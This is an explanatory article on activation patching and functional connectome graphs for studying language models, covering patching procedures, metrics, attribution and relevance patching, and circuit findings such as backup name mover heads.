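# Activation Patching and Functional Connectome Graphs in Language Models

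## What are activation patching and functional connectome graphs?

Activation patching and functional connectome graphs are two methods for studying the inside of a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of the model's internal state during a run and measures how the output changes, to test whether that part matters. To make a functional connectome graph (a functional graph, for short), a researcher records the activity of many parts of the model while it processes text and links the parts whose activity varies together. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its parts work, and both derive from experiments on brains.

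A link in a functional graph means that two parts of the model correlate, while a patching effect means that changing one part changed the output. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates patching with the prompt "The capital of France is", and the same prompt can be used to show how a transformer works.

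The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; we assume that each of the five words is one token. For each token the model looks up a learned vector, called the embedding, and many models add another vector that encodes the token's place in the text. The result is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Gaperon would turn this prompt into five vectors of that size and update all five in every layer. An activation is any number or vector that a model computes internally while processing a text.

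Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position. The head also computes a value at each position, takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP, whose units are the model's neurons, works on one position at a time. In the France prompt, the vector at "is" therefore starts out with no information about France, and only attention heads can bring it there.

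After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model uses the last position because it is the only one with access to the whole prompt, since information cannot flow from later positions to earlier ones. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest score.

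Since everything adds into the stream, one can take a score apart. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the simplest case, a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP. The final vector there is

$$x = x_{embed} + x_{pos} + \sum_h out_h$$

where $out_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the stream. The logit of a token $t$ is the dot product $x \cdot u_t$, with $u_t$ the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $t$. A head's share in the score for "Paris" is then $out_h \cdot u_{Paris}$. In a deeper model the final vector is still a sum, but these direct shares leave something out, because later heads and MLPs take in what a head has added and respond to it. To catch those indirect effects, a researcher has to change the head's output and let the rest of the model run.

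From here on, a component is any part of the model that a researcher chooses to study. It can be a head, a layer, a neuron, one coordinate of the residual stream, or a sparse feature (a learned unit discussed again at the end of this section).

### Observing a component and changing it

Suppose a neuron is active at the word "is" whenever the prompt mentions France. We can ask what the neuron's activity varies with, and what would change if we altered that activity. Recordings over thousands of prompts can answer the first question, but they don't show whether the rest of the model uses the activity.

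Researchers often observe a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. A successful probe is evidence only that the activations carry information about the property, which Millière and Buckner distinguish from representing it. In their analogy, if someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. For an activation pattern to count as representing a feature of the text, they also require that it influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task and that it be capable of misrepresenting the feature.

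Millière and Buckner use interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables stay fixed. Causation therefore has a direction, unlike correlation. If the France neuron drives the score for "Paris", then changing the neuron changes the score, but overwriting the score doesn't change the neuron.

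Observation is still useful. A researcher who silences a neuron and sees the answer change learns that the neuron matters for that prompt, but may still not know what it encodes or which other components are active along with it.

### Ancestors in brain research

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain area does from what an animal or a patient loses when the area is damaged. Researchers study neural networks in a similar way through ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and check what gets worse. In the 1980s, researchers ablated randomly chosen units and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in brains. But ablation is imprecise because networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts, so removing a neuron disturbs many things at once.

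Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher gives a component the value it had on another prompt. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model runs on "The capital of Germany is", but one component's activation is taken from the run on the France prompt. If the score for "Paris" then rises substantially, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the model uses that information to produce its answer. Imposing a particular state is more like stimulating a brain than damaging it. The closest laboratory technique is perhaps optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that have been genetically modified to respond to it.

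Functional graphs come from brain recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Both produce a series of measurements over time for each region or sensor. Researchers compute how strongly each pair of series correlates, then draw a graph with the regions or sensors as nodes and the correlations as edges. This graph is a functional connectome, whereas a connectome in the original sense maps a brain's physical connections. In a language model, a component's activations across the tokens of a text can replace the time series. Researchers can use the graph to look for patterns that can't be found by examining components one at a time, such as clusters of densely linked nodes and hubs, which have unusually many or unusually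 strong edges compared with other nodes.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity, and Karl Friston did much to make the distinction standard in brain imaging. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, the axons and synapses. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, whatever its cause, and effective connectivity as the influence that one system exerts over another. McIntosh (2010) traces the terms "functional" and "effective" connectivity to electrical recordings from several cells at once, and Friston and colleagues trace the idea of effective connectivity to work by Gerstein and Perkel in the 1960s. Effective connectivity originally meant the simplest circuit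 diagram that would explain the recorded responses.

An anonymous position paper, *A Path Already Walked*, applies the scheme to transformers. It proposes tests but reports no experiments, so its pairings are only suggestions about vocabulary.

| Connectivity | In a brain | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Axons and synapses | Architecture and weights |
| Functional | Correlation between fMRI or EEG signals | Correlation between activations |
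| Effective | Influence of one region on another, which researchers often estimate by fitting a causal model to the signals | Influence of one component on another, which researchers can measure by patching |

The pairings are approximate. Every component in a transformer adds to the same residual stream, and every component in a later layer takes its input from that stream, so a wiring diagram without weights would connect nearly every component to every component in later layers. Almost all the structural information is in the weights. For effective connectivity, the usual patching experiment measures how a component affects the model's output, but an edge between two components requires measuring how the activation of one responds when the researcher changes the other.

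Functional and effective connectivity can differ greatly even in a very small system. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* describes a chain in which one node influences a second and the second influences a third. All three then correlate, including the two ends, which have no direct connection, so a few real influences produce a dense set of correlations. The paper's worked example assumes that the hidden neuronal states can be observed directly and without noise, yet nearly all the weak effective connections still appear as strong functional ones. Better recordings therefore don't remove the difference, which matters for language models because their internal states can be observed without noise.

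### Access to a model and access to a brain

Even the wiring of a brain is hard to map. Until recently, researchers knew the complete structural connectivity of only one adult organism, the nematode *C. elegans*, according to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*. In living humans they rely on diffusion imaging, which infers fibre tracts from the movement of water. This method misses long-range pathways and reports false ones, according to *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness*. *Visualizing Weights* notes that even a perfect wiring diagram would show only that a connection exists, not whether it excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

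*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists the ways in which studying artificial neural networks is easier than studying brains. Researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, without recording noise, and return later to exactly the same neurons. They can look up the weights, and they can silence any neuron or set it to any value. Researchers elsewhere can also work on the identical network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons. Exact repetition is especially useful for patching because if two runs differ only in one inserted activation, any difference in the output comes from that activation.

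Friston and colleagues note that coupling between brain areas is largely reciprocal, and that the resulting loops rule out some methods of causal analysis. In a single run of a transformer, however, influence passes only from lower layers to higher ones and never from later positions to earlier ones. So if two heads in different layers are correlated, only the lower one can have affected the other, though it may well not have.

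All of this requires access to the model's weights. Researchers outside the company have almost none of these advantages when a model is available only through a chat window.

### Why full access is not yet an explanation

Someone with all the weights could write the model out as one enormous mathematical function. Millière and Buckner consider this description useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a specific context. That seems right, because nobody could find the part of the formula that explains why the model answered "Paris." In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to the binary code of a compiled program, which a person has to reverse engineer to understand.

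Neurons are hard to interpret partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This happens because networks can represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions, which is called superposition. To separate the features, researchers train an auxiliary network. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a vector of activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder similarly learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The learned units are called sparse features because each is active on few tokens, and people often find them easier to interpret than neurons. They are not a definitive list of what the model computes, since the reconstruction leaves an error, and *A Path Already Walked* cites work in which sparse autoencoders gave inconsistent features from one training run to the next.

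Better units don't make the weights readable either. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests this under very favourable conditions, on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers fitted a transcoder to its MLP and multiplied out the matrices, so that each pair of interacting units (tokens, positions, features, outputs) had its own weight, about 331 million in all. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, "E" has to follow the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That continuation never occurs in the training text, so whenever the weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers call this an interference weight, a by-product of passing interactions among thousands of units through a residual stream of only 256 numbers.

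Many of the weights have almost no effect. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the output raised the model's average prediction error by 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1 nats. Large weights are not always misleading. For example, one feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on fragments of Chinese characters, as expected. But the researchers could tell which large weights were misleading only by measuring how the weights affected predictions on actual text.

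## How is an activation patching experiment run?

Vig and colleagues first applied activation patching to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the intermediate steps through which a prompt affects the answer. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to look for where GPT models store facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The terms "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" all refer to activation patching or a variant of it.

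### The three runs

A patching experiment needs a task with clear right and wrong answers. One common task is indirect object identification, where the model continues a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, solves this task, and many later researchers have tested their patching methods on it.

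The researcher also needs a second prompt, which differs from the first in a detail that changes the answer. Swapping the giver's name gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves the activations of all the components under study.
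2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers carry on from there as usual.

To measure the effect, most researchers use the logit difference (LD), which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. Here that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", in all three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch produces by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

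$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. Recovery is then (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and a recovery of 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. Recovery can also fall outside this range. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports recoveries between −5 and −20 percent from patching single MLPs in the middle layers, and attributes them to a mismatch between the clean activation and the corrupted activations around it.

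A recovery of 0.75 should be compared with 0.5, not 0, because the two prompts are mirror images. If a patch only erased the information about who gave the drink, the model would favour neither name and the logit difference would be 0, which is already a recovery of 0.5, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*. Only recovery above 0.5 shows that the patch made the model prefer "Mary".

The logit difference also depends on factors unrelated to the task. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 small scores "John", the more common name, about 1 higher than "Mary" regardless of the prompt, and the total logit difference is only about 3. Running each pair in both directions, so that each prompt serves once as the clean one, cancels this advantage on average. Researchers also average over many pairs because any single pair can have quirks.

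### Repeating the patch across the model

Each patched run tests one component, so the researcher repeats the third run for every layer, position or head of interest. Researchers often start with the residual stream, patching one layer and one position at a time. If each word and the comma count as a token, the Mary and John prompt has 14 positions, which makes 168 combinations in a model with 12 layers. But the two prompts are identical until one of the names is repeated, and the model passes no information from later positions to earlier ones, so the first nine positions have the same activations in both runs. Patching them has no effect, so only the other five positions need testing, which takes 60 patched runs.

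Nanda ran this sweep on GPT-2 small with a nearly identical sentence. Patching worked at the position of the giver's name in the early layers and at the last word, "to", in the late layers. The change happened around layers 7 and 8, and patching the positions in between had hardly any effect. Some of this follows from the set-up. The giver's name is the only difference between the prompts, so restoring it at the start must restore everything. The model's answer comes from the last position, so restoring that position at the end must also work. The sweep showed at which layers the information moved, and that it moved directly rather than through "gave", "a" or "drink".

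The researcher can then patch the heads in those layers one by one, and then perhaps single neurons or sparse features. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends going from coarse to fine like this, ending with path patching, which restricts a patch to the connection between two components.

The patches so far have put clean activations into the corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, to test whether the clean activation was necessary. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the patch has removed 2 of the 6 points between the two runs, or a third of the gap. The same head could well score 0.75 in denoising and about 0.33 in noising. Despite the names, neither method requires random noise.

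### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The Mary and John prompts are both in English, and both should be completed with a name. A component that detects either fact has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect, however important the component is. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this selectivity as patching's main advantage over plain ablation.

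It also means that a small change of wording can change the result. When the researcher swaps the giver, the right answer changes from the first name in the sentence to the second, so a patch may pick up a component that tracks the name or one that tracks its position. The researcher can keep the position fixed by using "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the corrupted prompt, because "John" is then both the right answer and the first name. Heimersheim and Nanda also list a version with three unrelated names, which removes the task because no name is repeated. They advise narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for checking a proposed circuit.

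The prompts usually need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. *Week 5*, a Northeastern University course page on causal methods, gives "France" and "Germany" as a good pair and "France" and "The United States of America" as a bad one.

Meng and colleagues avoided the search for matching prompts by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject. The noise has to be about three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, because with slightly less the model can still recover the right answer. The method works for any prompt, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data.

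Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice between Gaussian noise and matched prompts affects the results. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak almost vanished with matched prompts. Across window sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

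They then repeated the comparison on the indirect object task, using GPT-2 small and 500 prompts. They corrupted the second mention of the giver and patched each attention head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads, and checked the detected heads against the known circuit. When they used the probability of the right answer as the metric, the two methods found different parts of the circuit.

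| Heads in the known circuit | What they do | Found with matched prompts | Found with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the name they attend to into the answer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that a name has occurred before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads | Detect and continue repeated text | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
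| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Both methods did poorly, missing most of the name movers, which write the answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead of the third, they found all three name movers with nearly every combination of method and metric. The choice of which words to corrupt can therefore matter more than the method of corrupting them.

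Gaussian noise also seems to break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. Matched prompts preserved this pattern with the two names' roles swapped, but noise split the attention almost evenly between them, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully repaired the behaviour after a matched corruption (recovery 1.04), but only about half repaired it after noise (0.49). One head in the first layer appeared to harm performance under noise, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer matched prompts where they exist.

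### Probability, logit difference or KL divergence

The choice of metric can change the result even if the three runs stay the same. If we assume for simplicity that the model gives all its probability to the two names, the invented logit differences of 3, −3 and 1.5 correspond to probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.82 for "Mary". Normalised in the same way, the recovery is 0.85 using probabilities and 0.75 using logit differences.

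The discrepancy is much larger for a component that makes the right answer less likely. If restoring such a component lowers the logit difference from −3 to −5, the change is a third of the gap in logits. But the probability of "Mary" falls only from 0.05 to 0.01, because it was already near zero, and that change is less than a twentieth of the gap in probabilities.

Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem. Their matched corruption reduced the average probability of the right name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect of about −0.027 to count as detected, and one of the two negative name movers fell short at −0.022. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but still detected both using the logit difference.

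The metric also affected where the model seemed to process facts. With matched prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the summed MLP effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. The claim that the model processes a fact mainly at the last token of its subject looks much weaker when measured by logit difference.

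Both of these metrics use the scores of particular answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution is from the clean one, and the patching effect is how much a patch reduces this divergence. This suits tasks without an obvious wrong answer, but the KL divergence is also affected by changes unrelated to the task. If a patch disturbs a head that raises the score of every name, the KL divergence may change, but the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John" should stay roughly the same.

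Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference and matched prompts, based on experiments with models of up to six billion parameters. Researchers have adopted the logit difference more widely than matched prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes normalised recovery of the logit difference as standard, but the 2026 study of language-switching triggers still corrupts its prompts with Gaussian noise, averaging over five random seeds per prompt to make the results more stable. That study also adapts the logit difference to a task with no single right word, by subtracting the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French ones.

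### Windows of layers and types of ablation

Meng and colleagues patched several adjacent MLPs together and moved this window up through the model. Patching a window can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on GPT-2 XL with the original noise and metric. No layer stood out much when patched alone, but windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums.

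They suggest two explanations. Patching a whole window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, and the layers may also do something together that none can do alone. In either case, the effect belongs to the whole window, so one can't assign it to the middle layer. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

A researcher can also ablate the component. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, so neither needs a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and the later layers may never have received it in training. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another prompt, and is the same as noising when that prompt is the corrupted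 one. It usually keeps the model closer to its normal states than the other two methods do, and it lets the researcher choose which information to replace.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Patching each of its 307,200 neurons at every position would take about 31 million runs.

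Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects at once. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference in the corrupted run as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed. Let $\delta = a_{clean} - a_{corrupted}$ be the change that a patch would make. The exact effect is $M(a_{corrupted} + \delta) - M(a_{corrupted})$, and a Taylor expansion gives

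$$M(a_{corrupted} + \delta) - M(a_{corrupted}) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla M$ contains the slope of the logit difference in each coordinate of the activation, and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how these slopes change as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation difference by the corresponding slope and adds up the products, treating the logit difference as a linear function of the activation.

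The speed-up comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a model is trained. A single backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradient for every activation. Researchers can estimate every patch from these gradients and one forward pass on each prompt. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes instead of 120,000, which is 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, since a researcher could find the important layers first and patch individual heads only there.

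He presents the method as a way to shortlist components, which the researcher then checks with exact patches. A false alarm wastes only one run, but a low estimate for a component that matters is a serious error because nobody will go back to check that component.

### Where the approximation fails

These errors arise when the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of the whole step. For example, suppose a component acts only by raising an attention score $x$ in a later head. That head turns the score into an attention weight $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and the logit difference is $6\sigma(x) - 3$. If a patch raises the score from −6 to 6, the logit difference goes from about −3 to about 3, and recovery is nearly complete. But the slope of the logit difference at −6 is only 0.015, so multiplying it by the step of 12 gives an estimated effect of 0.18, or a recovery of 0.03.

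Attention weights stuck near zero or one are called saturated. *AtP\**, a 2024 refinement of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, identified them as a blind spot of the method. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. In the invented example, the required change is 6, far outside the region where the starting slope is informative.

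In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Heads and MLPs receive the residual stream through layer normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size. This rescaling is close to linear when a patch alters a small part of the stream, but patching the residual stream replaces all of it. The first MLP acts partly as an extension of the word embeddings, and there is no reason to expect the logit difference to change linearly between one word and another.

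In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they reported the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of exact effects. They also calculated the second term of the expansion, which requires another backward pass, and tried a version that divides the patch into five steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one.

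| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second term | With second term, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On factual recall, the estimates were poor even after correction. The tasks are not strictly comparable, since Zhang and Wang swapped names in one and put a random token into the prompt in the other, which may have moved the activations further. In Pythia-410M, the step was too long for the expansion, and adding the second term all at once doubled the error.

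Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), and correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors of more than 750 percent. One duplicate token head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher with a shortlist of twenty would have dropped it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

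It is less clear whether the correction is worth the extra computation. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the simple version and ten for the five-step version, while an exact patch of the same head needs one forward pass. Once attribution patching has flagged a few doubtful heads, patching them exactly appears to take less computation and give more accurate results. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of exact patches to correct the other estimates. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error.

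### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presents relevance patching, which multiplies the activation difference $\delta$ by a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique that works backwards from the model's output, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that produced it. The rules for dividing the score aim to keep its total constant from layer to layer.

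The rules treat the troublesome non-linear parts of a transformer as constants. They keep the scaling factor in layer normalisation and the attention weights in each attention head at their values from the current run. GELU, a common activation function for neurons, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and relevance patching holds that factor fixed. The coefficient for a neuron is then its output divided by its input, which varies less erratically than the local slope. The calculation still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

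Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models. In the most striking case, the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching also clearly improved the correlation for the residual stream, but improved it less for the outputs of attention layers.

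Relevance patching holds attention weights fixed, so it gives no credit to a component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads work this way. How often this matters is uncertain. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of patching a whole state, so most of that effect didn't depend on changes in those weights. The rules also have to fit the architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method only on single-token answers with known counterpart prompts. Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so their error figures don't show which repair is better.

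### An experiment on misleading code comments

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to computer code. Comments and function names describe what code is meant to do, but they can be wrong. The researchers wanted to know what language models do when these descriptions don't match the code, and where in the model the conflict has its effect.

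One study used 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the first, the code and wording agreed. The second changed the wording, for instance from "even" to "odd", and the third changed the code, for instance from a 0 to a 1. Each change kept the number of tokens the same in all four models studied, which had seven or eight billion parameters. The models then predicted the output of each function. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when code and wording conflicted, and many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading words implied.

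They cached the residual stream at every layer and position from the first changed token onwards, then inserted the activations one at a time into the run on the other version. They did this in both directions. They measured normalised recovery, using the logits of the two competing outputs in place of those for "Mary" and "John". They left out pairs whose clean and corrupted logit differences were less than 0.1 apart, because dividing by such a small gap can make a trivial change look like a large recovery.

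The best recovery at the changed words came around layer 2, with a median of 1.01, and the best recovery at the last token came around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00. Both values are close to what the design guarantees, for the same reason as in the Mary and John sweep. The more interesting result is in the middle layers, typically around layers 10 and 11, where the information appeared at a few other tokens of the program. For example, in one function that tested whether a number was even, the changed word was "odd", and the information later appeared at the "0" that the code compared with the remainder.

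Abdelsalam and colleagues counted a token as such a carrier if patching it gave a recovery of at least 0.3. The median run had only one carrier, and the median recovery at carriers was 0.52. That figure is high partly because the threshold excludes weaker tokens, but the layers at which carriers peaked hardly changed when they set the threshold at 0.2 or 0.5. Because they patched the whole residual stream, they could tell at which layer and token the information was available, but not which heads or MLPs put it there.

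They also had the models write unit tests, short checks that a function returns the expected value. For patching, they cut each test off just before the expected value, as in "assert compute(4) ==", and compared the model's score for the value the code would return with its score for the value the wording implied. Some of the carriers were now in text the model had written itself, and these peaked around layers 11 to 13, slightly later than the carriers in the original program, which peaked around layers 8 to 10.

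## What does a patching result show about a component?

A patching result shows that changing a component changed the output on particular prompts, with a particular replacement. Researchers usually want to conclude more, such as that the model needs the component, that it stores a fact there, or that the component computes something specific. Each conclusion needs further evidence, and researchers have identified several mistakes that can occur in drawing them.

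### Necessity and sufficiency

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. In both, components A and B feed a component C, and only C feeds the output. In the AND circuit, C gives the right answer only if A and B both have their clean activations. In the OR circuit, either clean activation is enough.

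| Circuit | Patched component | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A or B alone | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| AND | C | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer |
| OR | A or B alone | No effect | Restores the answer |
| OR | C | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer |

The results differ because the rest of the model is in a different state in each test. Noising A leaves B clean, so an OR circuit still works. Denoising A leaves B corrupted, so an AND circuit still fails. A sweep that patches one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of the two circuits.

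If components add their contributions to the logit difference independently, denoising and noising give the same score. For example, if the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and component A supplies 4 of those 6 points and B supplies 2, then A scores two thirds in both tests. A mismatch between the scores suggests that components interact. If a head scores 0.75 in denoising but 0.33 in noising, patching in its clean activation restores three quarters of the gap between the runs, but patching in its corrupted activation removes only a third, probably because other components can do part of its work.

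Denoising can also make a late component look self-sufficient, because its clean activation already includes the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer, while denoising the head does not. The model still needs the head, since noising it breaks the answer.

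Patching single components can also fail to show how they are connected. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B amplifies the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look the same when one patches whole components. Path patching can tell them apart, because A's direct path to the output has an effect only in the second.

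### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Real models contain something like OR circuits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) simultaneously ablated all three name mover heads of GPT-2 small, which copy "Mary" into the answer, by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the most direct influence on the answer after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers even before the ablation, while others had behaved differently, including one that seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

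Taken alone, the 5 percent figure could make the name movers seem unimportant. The redundancy also makes it harder to check a proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads of their circuit, ablated all the others, and found that the circuit retained 87 percent of the model's logit difference. However, a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the negative name movers did at least as well on this test, so the test can't detect missing redundant parts.

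They therefore added a stricter test called completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. The intact model's logit difference is only 3.56, so even this unusually detailed circuit leaves out something important.

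Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They called the behaviour the Hydra effect, and the general term for such compensation within a run is self-repair.

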